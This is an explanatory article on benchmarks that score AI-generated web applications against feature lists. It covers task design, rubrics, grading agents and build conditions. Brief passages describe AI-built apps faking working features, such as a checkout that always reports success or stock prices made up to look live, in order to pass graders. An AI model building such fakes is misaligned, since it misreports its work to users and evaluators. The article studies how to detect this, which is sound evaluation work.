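# Benchmarks that grade AI-built interactive applications from feature lists

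## What these benchmarks are, and one followed from prompt to score

Benchmarks for AI-built applications measure how well a language model can turn a written description into working software. The model receives a list of features that an application, such as a dashboard, game, booking site or office tool, must have. It writes the code and gets the application running. A grader then opens the application, tries the features and records which ones work. Depending on the benchmark, the final score is the share of features that work, the share of user journeys that succeed from start to finish, or the share of applications with no faults.

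These benchmarks measure functional correctness, meaning whether the features on the list work as described when the application is running. Grading is based on the application's behaviour, not its code or appearance. Other benchmarks of the same tools grade appearance. For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) had experts compare the visual quality of generated sites in pairs, collecting more than 4,000 judgements on 300 sites. A good-looking site can do well in these comparisons even if its search bar doesn't work.

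### Why unit tests do not carry over

Most earlier coding benchmarks rely on unit tests, which call a function with a known input and compare the output with the right answer. A test of a function called "median", for instance, might pass in 1, 3 and 9 and expect 3. HumanEval has the model write one function from a short description. SWE-bench has it fix a reported bug in existing code, and unit tests check the fix. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) compares these benchmarks with its own suite of whole web applications and finds that none of them covers building an app from nothing. Whoever writes a HumanEval or SWE-bench test knows in advance what the function is called or how the code is laid out, but when a model builds a whole app, nobody knows these details until it has finished.

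Vals AI, the evaluation company behind Vibe Code Bench, ran into this problem while designing the benchmark. According to Krishnan (2025), *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, the team described the wanted behaviour in plain language and left the app's structure to the model, which ruled out ready-made unit tests. Using such tests would have meant dictating the structure in the prompt, down to the names of the app's endpoints (the addresses at which the server half of an app answers requests), and no ordinary user writes prompts like that. For a while, the team had a language model read each finished app's code and write unit tests or browser scripts to fit. It later dropped both and had an AI agent click through the app, because only that method agreed well with human testers.

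Many different apps can satisfy the same feature list. Suppose a list says that users can delete their own messages. One model puts a bin icon beside each message, another puts the option in a menu, and a third adds a confirmation box. The feature works in all three apps, but a script that looks for a button labelled "Delete" fails at least one of them. Tran and colleagues wanted what they call implementation-agnostic evaluation, in which models may arrange the screen however they like as long as the behaviour users see matches the specification.

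Reading the code doesn't solve the problem, because a feature can exist in the code and still be out of a user's reach. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a broken button on an app's entry page. Everything behind the button may be complete, and a benchmark that inspects source code or a single screenshot may give credit for it, but users can't get to it. A person or an automated tester therefore has to use the app. *WebCraftBench* also notes that this introduces a new source of error, because when a check fails, the app may lack the feature or the tester may not have found it.

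### The parts of a benchmark

A *task* is one request to build an app. Its prompt usually contains a short description of the app and a *feature list*, the written requirements for what the finished app must do or show. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions, time limit and sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while it builds. The result is the *generated app*.

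Grading the app requires *checks*. A check tests one required behaviour and consists of an action and an expected result. For example, when the tester drags across part of a stock chart, the chart should highlight those dates. Some benchmark makers first write *acceptance criteria*, short statements of properties that an observer could confirm in the finished app, and make the checks from those. Others chain steps, called *substeps*, into a *workflow* that a user might go through. In an example from Tran and colleagues, the tester of a social media site creates an account, writes a post, comments on it and signs out.

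The *grader* is whatever decides whether a check has passed. It can be a script, a person, a *judge model* (a language model that scores recorded evidence such as screenshots) or a *browser agent* (a language model that operates a web browser by clicking, typing and reading the page). Any of these can give a *false failure*, marking a working feature as failed, or a *false pass*, marking a broken or missing feature as passed.

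The *pass rule* comes last and turns the results of individual checks into a pass or a score for the whole app. An app that passes nine of ten checks scores 90% under a rule that counts passed checks and zero under a rule that requires all of them.

### App-Bench, December 2025

AfterQuery's *App-Bench*, which Andrew Zhou and Sam Jung wrote up in December 2025, is small enough to follow from start to finish. AfterQuery is a commercial data company that offers training data for coding agents and other AI systems, along with custom evaluations. Its catalogue, *LLM training datasets and open benchmarks*, includes App-Bench among the datasets that anyone can download. The company therefore has a commercial reason to show that it can write good tasks and rubrics, and some of the firms whose tools it ranked are possible customers. But it published the prompts and rubrics, so outsiders can run the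 same tasks.

Each of the six tasks asks for a full-stack web application, meaning one with a database and a server behind the pages the user sees.

| App | What it has to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Financial dashboard | Live stock prices and news, charts, an AI chat, a public forum | 24 |
| Hospital dashboard | A shared board of beds and patients for admins, nurses and physicians | 33 |
| Legal assistant | An AI that answers questions from uploaded documents and web search | 22 |
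| Pharmacy system | Ordering for patients; stock, orders and private messages for pharmacists | 25 |
| Drawing game | A multiplayer draw-and-guess game that teaches vocabulary, with replays | 23 |
| Rental booking | Listings, search, booking, payments, photo and video uploads | 24 |

The prompt for the financial dashboard opens with a request for a "fully functional Bloomberg terminal style dashboard", after the data screens that professional traders use. The tool may request access keys for outside services, but it may ask no other questions and must make every technical decision itself. A numbered feature list follows. Among its requirements:

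- users can register, log in and log out, for one point each;
- stock prices update continuously, with no manual refresh;
- the news feed shows only articles about finance or stocks;
- users can select a range of dates directly on the stock chart;
- the app passes the selected dates to the AI chat as context, without further action by the user;
- a message in the public chat reaches every connected user with no page reload.

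Each requirement corresponds to one point on the rubric, the grader's marking sheet, and the rubric repeats the feature list almost word for word. "Implement user login functionality" in the prompt becomes "Application implements user login functionality" on the sheet. A tool therefore knows from the start everything on which it will be graded, and App-Bench tests whether it can deliver an explicit list, with little credit for guessing at what a user left unsaid. The six lists add up to 151 points. (AfterQuery's write-up mentions 23 requirements for the financial dashboard, but the published list has 24, and the total comes to 151 only with the larger number.)

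Some of these points depend on each other. Four consecutive requirements for the financial dashboard concern the date range: users select it, the chart highlights it, the app sends it to the AI chat, and the AI's answer refers to it. If the selection does not work, the other three have no date range to use, so a single bug can lose the app four points.

AfterQuery ran the tasks on ten products. Five were web builders, sites that build and host an app from a user's description: Orchids, v0, Bolt, Replit and Lovable. It classed the other five as coding assistants, which write code from instructions: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Google AI Studio. The coding assistants started from a bare project template in Next.js, a common framework for web apps, and had access to Supabase, a hosted service that provides a database and user accounts. Each product got three attempts at each task.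 Staff supplied keys and credentials on request, set up the outside services and put the finished app online, but did not correct any errors.

Two experienced full-stack developers then graded each app independently. They tried every feature on the rubric, checked whether data persisted in the database, and tested features involving several users at once. Each requirement scored either 1 or 0. Where the developers disagreed, they rechecked the app together and agreed on a grade. Appearance counted only when it stopped a feature from working. According to the AfterQuery project page, there were 4,530 judgements in total (151 requirements × three attempts × ten tools). The company describes this grading as purely objective, which overstates it somewhat. It gives no figure for how often the developers disagreed, and a requirement such as handling legal documents "securely" leaves a good deal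 to the interpretation of someone clicking through an app.

The final score is the total points a tool earned on all six apps, divided by 151. Only the best of the three attempts at each app counts, so the score is higher than a user should expect from a single try.

### What the tools got right and wrong

Orchids came first with 76.8%, or 116 of the 151 points. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, scored 67.5%, and v0 scored 64.9%. Bolt scored 53.6%, Google AI Studio 50.3%, Codex 38.4%, Replit 35.1%, Cursor 27.8% and Lovable 25.8%. Gemini CLI scored zero because it produced no usable app for any of the six tasks, and no tool completed all six.

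AfterQuery reports that web builders did slightly better on average than coding assistants. The published scores average about 51% for the builders and 37% for the assistants, but the gap shrinks to about five points without Gemini CLI. The builders consistently handled user accounts, databases and standard page layouts well, but tended to fall short when a requirement went beyond their platforms' ready-made features. The assistants could write any code and sometimes wrote fairly sophisticated code, but more of their apps failed to start.

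The choice of app mattered as much as the choice of tool. The financial dashboard was the easiest of the six apps, with an average score of 65.4%, while the hospital dashboard averaged 27.6%. Both figures appear to include Gemini CLI's score of zero; without it they would be about 73% and 31%. The hospital app's three types of user probably explain much of the difference. Several tools built a signup page with no way to choose a role, so every account was identical and the developers could not test anything that only an admin may do. This put many of the hospital rubric's 33 points at risk, including four for admin powers, such as managing beds and user accounts, and five for emergency alerts, which admins create.

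Roles also failed in other ways. Some apps let users choose a role at signup but never stored it in the database, so everyone logged in as a guest. In one app, the browser switched between two home pages every half second whichever role the user had picked, so neither page was usable even though both existed in the code.

The most common fault was a feature that was missing or replaced by a placeholder. Several apps had no search, or a search bar that did nothing, although the list explicitly required search. In the rental app, multiple tools left out the calendar for choosing dates and offered either a plain text field or no date selection at all. One builder repeatedly failed to store user accounts in a database, as the list also required. All-or-nothing points are good at catching placeholders, since a button that looks right but does nothing earns no points. However, a feature with a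 small defect also earns nothing.

Another group of failures came from outdated library calls. Several coding assistants wrote code for older versions of Next.js and Supabase, calling functions that no longer existed or handling cookies in a way that newer versions of Next.js reject. Many of these apps could not run without manual repairs, which App-Bench's rules did not allow, so an error in a few lines could make every feature that depended on it fail. Among the apps that did run, some had buttons or chat boxes disabled by mistake, and in one an element covered almost the entire interface. Almost none had a layout suited to phones, but this did not directly lower their scores because no requirement called for one.

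These results come from the tools and models of December 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. On Vibe Code Bench, a larger suite of similar apps, the best model in the paper by Tran and colleagues passed 61.8% of workflows. On 3 December 2026, the leaderboard in Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 83.52%, even though Vals AI had by then changed the pass rule to require all of a workflow's substeps instead of 90%.

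### The main suites

Few other groups grade by hand, and most suites now use scripts or models. Krishnan ruled out hand grading for Vals AI as too slow and too expensive. Every suite in Liu and colleagues' comparison dates from 2025 or 2026. Three of the 2025 suites run on scripts. Web-Bench uses test suites, FrontendBench uses fixed sequences of actions, and ArtifactsBench has a judge model look at screenshots taken at set stages.

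In most of the 2026 suites, an agent uses the app. The agent works from a checklist in WebGen-Bench and *MiniAppBench*, and from a specification in WebGameBench, a suite of browser games. In *WebRISE* (2026), it follows a contract that sets out how the page must change in response to each action. In *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent carries out test plans written from the user's point of view, both on new apps and on features added to existing ones. In WebCraftBench, an agent explores the app without seeing the acceptance criteria, and judge models then apply those criteria to the recorded evidence. *DashArena* (2026) instead uses a judge model to compare two dashboards and predict which is better, without a fixed list of features to check.

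Like App-Bench, ViBench and WebCraftBench were made by organizations with a stake in the results. Replit, one of the builders App-Bench graded, developed ViBench with the investment firm Georgian, which has invested in Replit, according to Vaezipoor in *Vibe Check*. WebCraftBench comes from Tencent's Hunyuan team, which builds language models.

The number of tasks in a suite is a poor guide to how closely it tests each app. App-Bench has six tasks with about 25 points each. WebCraftBench has 369 tasks with an average of 13.8 acceptance criteria each, and Vibe Code Bench has 100 with an average of about 100 substeps each.

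| Suite | Year | Type of app | Tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Bench | 2025 | Web development projects | 1,000 | Scripted tests |
| FrontendBench | 2025 | Web front ends | 148 | Scripted actions with fixed rules |
| ArtifactsBench | 2025 | Interactive visual pages | 1,825 | Judge model on staged screenshots |
| App-Bench | 2025 | Full-stack web apps | 6 | Two developers |
| Vibe Code Bench | 2025 | Full-stack web apps | 100 | Browser agent following workflows |
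| ViBench | 2026 | Web apps, new and extended | 15 apps | Browser agent following test plans |
| WebGen-Bench | 2026 | Web apps | 101 | Browser agent with a checklist |
| MiniAppBench | 2026 | Small interactive HTML apps | 500 | Browser agent with a checklist |
| WebGameBench | 2026 | Browser games | 111 | Browser agent with a specification |
| WebRISE | 2026 | Interactive web pages | 442 | Browser agent with a contract, plus fixed rules |
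| DashArena | 2026 | Analytic dashboards | 234 | Judge model comparing pairs |
| WebCraftBench | 2026 | Web apps from real user requests | 369 | Exploring agent, then judge models |

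## Collecting requests and writing testable feature lists

Before any model writes code, benchmark makers decide which apps to request, how much detail to put in each prompt, and which details to check. They usually find requests, filter them, rewrite them into clear prompts, split each prompt into acceptance criteria or workflows, and audit every check against the prompt so that no model loses credit for leaving out something that wasn't requested.

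Vibe Code Bench uses requests invented by Vals AI. MiniAppBench, from Ant Group and two universities, rewrites real user queries, while Tencent's WebCraftBench keeps the users' own words.

| | Vibe Code Bench | MiniAppBench | WebCraftBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the requests | Ideas modelled on existing products | Queries to a live app-generating service | Requests typed into an internal comparison site |
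| Tasks | 100 | 500 | 369 |
| Final wording | GPT-5, edited by two product managers | A language model | The users |
| Basis for grading | 964 workflows with 10,131 substeps | One reference document per task | 5,088 acceptance criteria |
| Writers of that basis | GPT-5, edited by two product managers | A language model following experts' guidelines | Three language models, then human reviewers |

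### Finding and filtering requests

Vals AI took its ideas from popular consumer apps, startup ideas from the investor Y Combinator, consulting case studies and the tools that companies commonly need in-house. Tran and colleagues classify 24 of the 100 specifications as apps for personal use, such as a habit tracker, 45 as products that a lone founder might build, such as a parking reservation service, and 31 as company tools, such as a system for approving purchases. Because the team invented the requests, it could control the mix, and it made sure that 28 apps need email, payments or both. Including these apps lowered the scores. On the test set, the average model passed 34% of workflows in apps with no outside service and 13% in apps that needed both. No user typed these requests, so their realism depends on Vals AI's sense of what people want.

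MiniAppBench sampled from tens of millions of real queries and discarded incoherent text and follow-up messages from longer conversations, which left 3,234. A language model then removed queries that were vague or offered nothing to interact with, and people confirmed that each remaining idea could work as a web page, which left 1,123.

The team kept a query only if it called for interaction that no standard template supplies, such as dragging, simulating or playing, and depended on some real-world principle, such as gravity or the number of days in a week. A request for a page where users add, edit and delete notes fails the first test. The queries are real, but they poorly represent what people ask for, because the selection leaves out the ordinary record-keeping apps that fill much of Vibe Code Bench and App-Bench. Science makes up 37% of the final tasks and games make up 24%, after the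 team deliberately cut games below their share of real traffic.

WebCraftBench has the lightest filter. Its requests come from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena, a public site where people compare two apps built from the same request and vote for one. Liu and colleagues had three annotators vote on each request and dropped those that made no sense, depended on missing files or did not ask for a web app. Software then removed near-duplicates by comparing wording and meaning.

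The team does not report how many requests it started with, but such filters can remove most of them. For *WebCoderBench*, an earlier suite with the same first author, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled 5,000 requests from one week of traffic on a partner company's service and kept 1,572. The discarded requests included some that a plain HTML page could not satisfy.

The 369 remaining WebCraftBench requests range from 7 to 37,903 characters, with a mean of 601 and a median of 105, about a sentence or two. Annotators judged 135 requests clear, 134 intermediate and 100 vague, so 63.4% do not fully specify the app.

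### Rewriting requests into prompts

For each Vibe Code Bench idea, GPT-5 drafted a specification and 6 to 23 workflows to test it. Two product managers then edited the specification and marked each workflow as accepted, in need of changes or rejected. The finished specifications read like briefs from a non-programmer. According to Krishnan, they are longer than the requests people usually type into app builders and much shorter than a company's full product document. The team wanted them clear enough that developers working independently could each build an app that passes every test.

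The published example is a social network called Zeeter. Its specification defines two kinds of user, guests and members, and groups the features under headings such as posts, feed and notifications. Members can write posts of up to 280 characters and can edit or delete only their own. Guests can read public posts but cannot like, comment or follow. Ten workflows with 80 substeps test these features.

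The MiniAppBench team used its 1,123 queries as seeds. A language model wrote variants of them with other scenarios, settings and kinds of interaction, then rewrote both seeds and variants to be explicit, self-contained and feasible. This brought the pool to 1,974. The team said it had the queries rewritten so that the benchmark would measure how well models build apps, not how well they resolve ambiguity. One finished prompt gives a feature list in a single sentence, asking for a timeline editor in which users can add points, drag them, set their colours and labels, zoom, and export the timeline as an image. A model wrote the final wording of all 500 tasks, and some ask for apps that no user requested, though they derive from real queries.

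*LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach in between. The team collected seed requests from tutorials, social media and an older benchmark, then had three models rewrite each one in the voice of an end user, a designer, a project manager and a developer. The end user's version gives only the goal, while the developer's covers components and edge cases. From about 4,000 candidates, the team picked 100 by hand: 46 that state little more than an intention, 41 in the style of a product document and 13 that describe functions. This method produces requests at several levels of detail, but they are all written by models imitating people in these roles.

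### Splitting prompts into criteria

WebCoderBench supplies a compact example of how a request becomes a checklist. A user asks for a Pomodoro timer (a timer for working in fixed intervals) with a minimalist design and a sound at the end, and names two colours. The functional checklist has five entries:

- set the timer's duration;
- start it;
- pause it;
- reset it;
- play a sound when it ends.

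Only the sound appears in the request. Any timer has to start, and pausing and resetting are reasonable guesses. Setting the duration is more doubtful, since Pomodoro intervals are traditionally 25 minutes, and a builder who fixed the timer at 25 has arguably done what the user asked. Separate checklists cover appearance and content.

WebCraftBench follows the same procedure with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each independently drafted a checklist for every request. Claude Opus 4.8 merged the three drafts by majority vote, and human experts validated the result. Of the 5,088 criteria, 2,706 concern functions, 1,447 concern content and 935 concern appearance. Each task has between 2 and 77 criteria, depending on how much the user wrote.

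Majority voting removes one model's odd ideas, but not assumptions that all three share. All three also compete in the ranking, so an app that one of them builds may match the checklist partly because the same model helped decide what the request implies. Claude Opus 4.8 is the most involved, because it also explored and judged the apps. It met 97.6% of functional criteria, the largest share of all 17 models. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a Google model as judge, the overall ranking barely changed. The checklists stayed the same in that test, however, so it cannot show whether it matters who wrote them. Testing with checklists written by people, or by models outside the ranking, would settle the question.

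For MiniAppBench, experts inspected apps that several models had built for 200 of the queries. They used the faults they found to write general guidelines, plus instructions for each subject area. A language model then followed these to write a reference for each task, listing what the grader should look for in the app's purpose, its static elements and its behaviour in use.

### Auditing the checks

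Vals AI has the strictest audit of the three. Anything a workflow tests must be stated in the specification or be clearly implied by it to a qualified engineer. Email addresses, usernames and other values must also appear in the specification, unless the tester can choose them freely. The product managers checked each workflow line by line against this rule. A language model then searched for remaining mismatches, steps that can't be done in a browser, contradictions about whether users need an account, and workflows that interfere with one another. People fixed the problems it found, and the team froze the set.

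The check on Zeeter's character limit, for example, passes this audit. The tester tries to publish a post of 281 letters and then one of 280. The specification sets the limit at 280 characters, so the app should block the first post and publish the second.

Other Zeeter steps are harder to defend. After the 281-letter attempt, the tester also expects a message explaining that the post is too long. Many apps refuse to accept the 281st character, so there is no overlong post to block and no message to show. Another workflow requires a success message after a member edits a profile, although the specification does not. Both messages have some support, because every model also receives general instructions that call for user feedback on all operations. An audit should therefore compare each check with everything the model received, including text outside the feature list.

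Neither those instructions nor the specification defines "Trending", one of two ways to sort Zeeter's feed. The workflow creates two posts, likes the older one once and checks that it ranks above the newer one. An app that requires several likes before a post counts as trending would fail.

Small gaps like these can make a whole workflow fail. The profile and character-limit workflows have six substeps each, so one miss leaves 83%, below the 90% required under the original pass rule. The Trending workflow has ten, so it passed with one miss under that rule but fails under the newer rule, which requires every substep. The simplest fix is to add a sentence to the specification, for example that Trending puts the posts with the most likes first.

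On MiniAppBench, the grader does much of this audit. The team did not correct the references by hand because they wanted to keep the method scalable and reproducible. Domain experts who reviewed the references found that they brought out principles a model might overlook when building the app. But the team instructs the grader to follow the query when a reference adds requirements, such as a display of the relationship between current and voltage that the user never requested. The grader must therefore decide again for each app which requirements are legitimate, and it may decide differently for two models that built the same thing. Removing the surplus requirements before any grading would avoid that.

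For WebCraftBench, human experts had to make sure that no criterion went beyond the user's request. Liu and colleagues do not report how many criteria the experts changed or removed, a count that would have shown how often the three models read too much into a request.

### Explicit lists or vague requests

Designers of these benchmarks have to decide how much the prompt reveals about the grading. An explicit feature list tells every model what the grader will check, so a failed check is the model's fault. Krishnan says Vals AI aims for this so that the difficulty comes from the task and not from an ill-defined prompt. App-Bench goes furthest with its one-to-one rubric, and *WebGameBench* (2026) likewise uses a single frozen specification for both building and judging.

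Such a suite measures how well a model implements a list of features, but a large part of building software for other people is working out what belongs on the list. For instance, almost all App-Bench apps lacked phone layouts, which were on no list, though AfterQuery calls them a common implicit expectation. The WebCraftBench requests also show that most users don't write feature lists.

Vague requests bring that judgement back into the test, but then somebody has to decide what the user meant. Sometimes there is only one sensible answer. One query in MiniAppBench asks for a simulator of a week's choices, and a generated app stopped after five days. Users wouldn't think to specify that a week has seven days, and graders already know it. But two competent developers could disagree about the Pomodoro timer's duration, so including it in the checklist turns a guess into a requirement. Limiting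 the checklist to what nobody could dispute leaves very little to check when the request is short, and almost any working app passes.

The results from WebCoderBench fit this second outcome. Liu and colleagues combined 24 measures into a score expressed in standard deviations from the average. Models scored about 0.06 above average on vague requests, almost exactly average on clear ones and slightly below average on those in between. These differences are small, but even the best of the 14 systems tested was only 0.14 above average overall. After reading the outputs, the team concluded that vague requests leave more freedom and fewer details to get wrong, while clear requests impose strict conditions that are easy to violate.

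This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 78 of the 1,572 requests were vague, and only three of the 24 measures, with 36% of the weight, compare the app with the request. If the explanation is right, a suite becomes easier as its share of vague requests grows, even though vague requests leave more to the developer's judgement.

MiniAppBench prompts spell out the features but leave facts about the world unstated, and a grader can check those facts without guessing at the user's taste. This works well for physics and calendars, but less well for a booking site, where the unstated expectations are conventions, such as whether guests can cancel. Someone building a benchmark for ordinary apps can include both kinds of prompt, but should report their scores separately because a combined average would depend on the mix.

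### Picking tasks that models fail

Makers who want a hard benchmark can also select tasks by how poorly existing models do on them. The MiniAppBench team ran baseline models on its 1,974 candidate tasks, sorted the tasks into easy, medium and hard by pass rate, and sampled 500, with a split of 30% easy, 40% medium and 30% hard. In the March 2026 results, the average model passed 17.05% of tasks and the best, GPT-5.2, passed 45.46%.

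The split goes a long way towards explaining the low average. Across the 16 models, the mean pass rate was 34.05% on easy tasks, 13.89% on medium and 4.34% on hard. Weighting these by the team's split gives

0.3 × 34.05 + 0.4 × 13.89 + 0.3 × 4.34 ≈ 17.1,

which is almost exactly the published average. With 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard tasks, the same models building the same apps would have averaged about 25%. The starting score of such a suite therefore describes the makers' selection as well as the models' ability, and it cannot show how often a model would satisfy a typical user.

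Selection by failure can also distort the ranking. Some tasks look harder than they are because models failed them by bad luck. A task can also count as hard because of a weakness specific to the baseline models, which gives other models an advantage. The MiniAppBench paper uses "baseline models" for both the models that set the tiers and the 16 it ranks. It cites the drop in pass rates from easy to hard as support for its tiers, but if the two groups are the same, the drop follows from how the team made the tiers.

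Vibe Code Bench has difficulty tiers too, but Tran and colleagues assigned them after the test, by sorting the tasks according to the average pass rate of the 16 models. The tiers did not affect which tasks were included, so they don't change the overall score. The fall in pass rate from 44% on easy tasks to 6% on hard ones is again a result of the sorting. Wang and colleagues avoided this circularity in LiveEvalBench. A language model rated each request by its number of views, its outside dependencies and the complexity of its interactions, and a fixed rule turned the ratings into three levels, which two of the researchers checked. Difficulty therefore depends only on the request and doesn't change as models improve.

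Liu and colleagues did not select WebCraftBench tasks by difficulty, and each of the 17 models met at least 87% of the functional criteria. These scores are much higher than MiniAppBench's, but the difference does not reflect task difficulty alone. WebCraftBench tested newer models with full coding tools, while the MiniAppBench models had to write a single page in one go. WebCraftBench also gives credit for each criterion met, whereas a MiniAppBench app must score above 0.8 on all three dimensions to pass. High scores do leave less room to tell good models apart, and the gap between the best and worst model on functional criteria is about ten points.

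### From requirement to check

The financial dashboard in App-Bench must let users "select a date range directly on the stock chart". To be testable, this requirement must also specify the app's starting state, the tester's actions, the expected result, and what should happen at the edge of the allowed range.

| Part of the check | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A logged-in user has the dashboard open at the chart of one stock. The chart shows at least three months of prices and has no selection on it. |
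| Action | On the chart itself, the tester selects a period from about one third of the way along to about two thirds. |
| Expected result | The app visibly registers the period, for example by shading it, zooming in on it or printing its first and last dates. The dates match the tester's choice to within a few days. |
| Boundary case | The tester selects everything from the first date on the chart to the last. The app accepts the selection and includes both dates. |

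Most of this wording prevents false failures. The word "directly" rules out a pair of date fields beside the chart, but the requirement does not specify a gesture, so the check must accept dragging, two clicks or movable handles. The expected result allows several visible signs because highlighting the period is a separate point on App-Bench's rubric. If this check required shading, an app without it would lose two points for one fault. Passing the dates to the AI chat is a separate requirement, so it needs its own check.

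The check's starting state depends on login and stock data, which are scored separately. Benchmark makers should decide beforehand whether a check that cannot start counts as failed, or testers will score it inconsistently.

The prompt does not mention dragging from right to left. Many charts support it, but engineers could disagree about whether the prompt implies it, so under Vals AI's rule, the maker should either add it to the prompt or leave it out of the check. Selecting the whole chart is a safer boundary case to test, because a user who can select dates on a chart can reasonably expect to select any date it shows.

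Another requirement for the same dashboard cannot be checked as written, although AfterQuery calls its requirements objectively testable. The app must display "real-time stock prices with continuous updates", with no manual refresh, but the requirement does not define how often prices must update. One tester might accept an update every minute and another might not. On a Sunday, the price stays still in both a correct app and a broken one. During trading hours, an app that generates small random changes looks as though it works. Testers also have no agreed price to compare with, because each tool is free to use a different data service.

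To fix the requirement, the maker can supply a price feed with known values and rewrite the text: "The dashboard shows the latest price from the supplied feed within ten seconds of a change, without a page reload." The tester opens the page, which shows 100.00, then changes the feed to 101.50 without touching the page. The page should show 101.50 within ten seconds. As a boundary case, the tester holds the feed at 101.50 for a minute, and the displayed price should not change. This catches apps that make up their prices. Because the feed is supplied, the whole check also works when markets are closed.

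The repair makes the prompt less natural, since ordinary users do not supply test feeds. Vals AI faced a similar conflict over unit tests. The maker can reduce the problem by leaving the ten seconds out of the prompt and allowing a minute in the check. The feed has to stay, because without it the tester cannot tell a real price from an invented one.

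## Setting the conditions under which the app is built

Two benchmarks can use the same feature list and still get very different apps, because the result also depends on what the model must deliver, which technology and tools it may use, how long it may work and how many tries it gets. Some of these conditions affect every model's score similarly, while others help some models more and can change the ranking.

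### A full application or a single page

Vibe Code Bench and MiniAppBench make nearly opposite choices.

| Condition | Vibe Code Bench | MiniAppBench |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | A web app with a database and, where needed, logins | One HTML file |
| Technology | React and Vite, with Supabase behind them | HTML, CSS and JavaScript |
| Time limit | Five hours | 15 minutes |
| Tools | Terminal, file editor, browser, database tools, web search | None |
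| Payments and email | Test versions of both | Forbidden |

In Vibe Code Bench, the model works in an isolated container, inside a modified version of OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents. It can install software, start servers and run any command. The general instructions require React, a library for building interfaces, and Supabase, the database service that App-Bench also supplied. The model must also package the app with Docker Compose, a program that builds and starts all the parts of an application with one command. The grader runs that command without any saved images from the build. An app that does not start fails all its workflows. In the paper by Tran and colleagues, 14% of the apps from the five lowest-scoring models did not start.

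In *MiniAppBench*, a model gives one response, a file that must run in a browser without a server or network connection. The prompt forbids outside data sources and calls to AI models, allows storage only in the user's own browser, and tells the model to include made-up data so that the app has content to display. These rules remove many of the ways a web app can fail to start. They also limit which features a list can include, since two people can't chat through such a page and an admin can't manage other people's accounts.

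*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 1,000 requests in two settings. In one, the model wrote a single HTML file with no tools. In the other, it worked on a React project and could edit files, install packages, build the project and search the web. An agent used each result and scored it out of 100. Nine of the 13 models did better with the single file. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, scoring 73.5 against 64.9 in React, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in both (84.2 against 83.3). On the functionality of interactive apps alone, the leading model depended on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.7 by 87.8 to 85.8 in React, but Opus 4.7 led by 87.8 to 82.2 with the single file.

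Running Opus 4.6 also cost more in the React setting, about $803 in total against $315 for the single files. The format and the tools changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The React tools didn't include a browser, so the models had to build a more complicated project without being able to try it out.

### Prescribed or free technology

Tran and colleagues prescribed a stack (the set of technologies an app uses) because apps built on freely chosen stacks varied too much to grade consistently at scale. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, is stricter, and each of its tasks fixes the framework version, the database, the port the app must respond on and the three user accounts needed for grading.

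Specifying the build conditions prevents failures unrelated to the app's features. When React apps in Cookie-Bench failed to install, 79% of the failures came from port collisions or path problems in the grading system, and 21% came from errors in the models' code.

Prescribing a stack may favour models that know it well. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VISTA*, a benchmark that asks agents to build apps from design mock-ups. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 build web apps with a free choice of technology and with a prescribed framework. On a score from 0 to 1, no estimated difference exceeded 0.023, and every confidence interval included zero. The test covered only two models and ten web apps, and the prescribed frameworks, such as Next.js and SvelteKit, are common, so the effect could be larger elsewhere. Still, prescribing a popular stack to make grading easier probably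 distorts the scores very little.

### Time limits

Five hours is a generous limit. In the paper by Tran and colleagues, 13 of the 16 models averaged less than an hour per app. Only GLM-5, which averaged 224 minutes, came close enough that the limit could have cut off many of its builds. MiniAppBench's 15-minute limit is also generous, since its slowest model averaged under three minutes.

Tran and colleagues limited clock time rather than steps because some harnesses can't count steps. However, clock time also depends on how fast the provider's servers respond. Vals AI now caps the number of turns at 1,000 as well. Its staff read through the builds and found that weaker models often kept changing files up to the limit and ended without a working app. Others submitted early with plenty of turns left.

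### Payments and email

Vibe Code Bench provides Stripe, a payment service, in a test mode where no real money moves, and MailHog, a mail server that catches outgoing messages so that a tester can read them. The app must make a real call to the test service, and the instructions forbid a fake checkout that always reports success. Under VISTA's instructions, by contrast, an app that has only placeholder keys for a service like Stripe should switch to a clearly labelled demo mode and let the user complete a mock purchase.

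The table breaks down the March 2026 scores by the services an app needed. Scores are the percentage of workflows passed on the 50 test apps.

| Services needed | Apps | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 71.25 | 63.58 | 34.18 |
| Email only | 4 | 55.00 | 46.25 | 23.20 |
| Payments only | 2 | 12.50 | 25.00 | 10.55 |
| Both | 7 | 29.58 | 41.59 | 13.49 |

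GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 61.77% over all 50 apps, so leaving out the services would have raised its published score by more than nine points. It leads Claude Opus 4.6 on apps without services and trails it on apps that need both. But that reversal depends on only seven apps. Each is worth about 14 points of the average, so a single app could account for the 12-point gap between the two models.

We can't attribute the whole drop from 71.25% to 29.58% to the services. Nobody built the same app with and without payments, and an app that takes payments probably has more screens, more rules and more kinds of user.

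### Browser use and self-testing

Models in Vibe Code Bench have 22 tools, but about 95% of their calls go to the terminal, the file editor, the browser and two database tools. The browser matters most for self-testing because it lets a model open its own app, click through it and find faults before submitting.

Tran and colleagues found that models that made more browser calls per app scored higher, with a correlation of r = 0.72 across the 16 models. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The correlation stayed at 0.72 when they controlled for the time each model took. The correlation between file edits and accuracy was only 0.09. They also used self-testing to explain why GPT-5.2, which made 26.4 browser calls per app, did so much better than the related GPT-5.2-Codex, which made 9.4.

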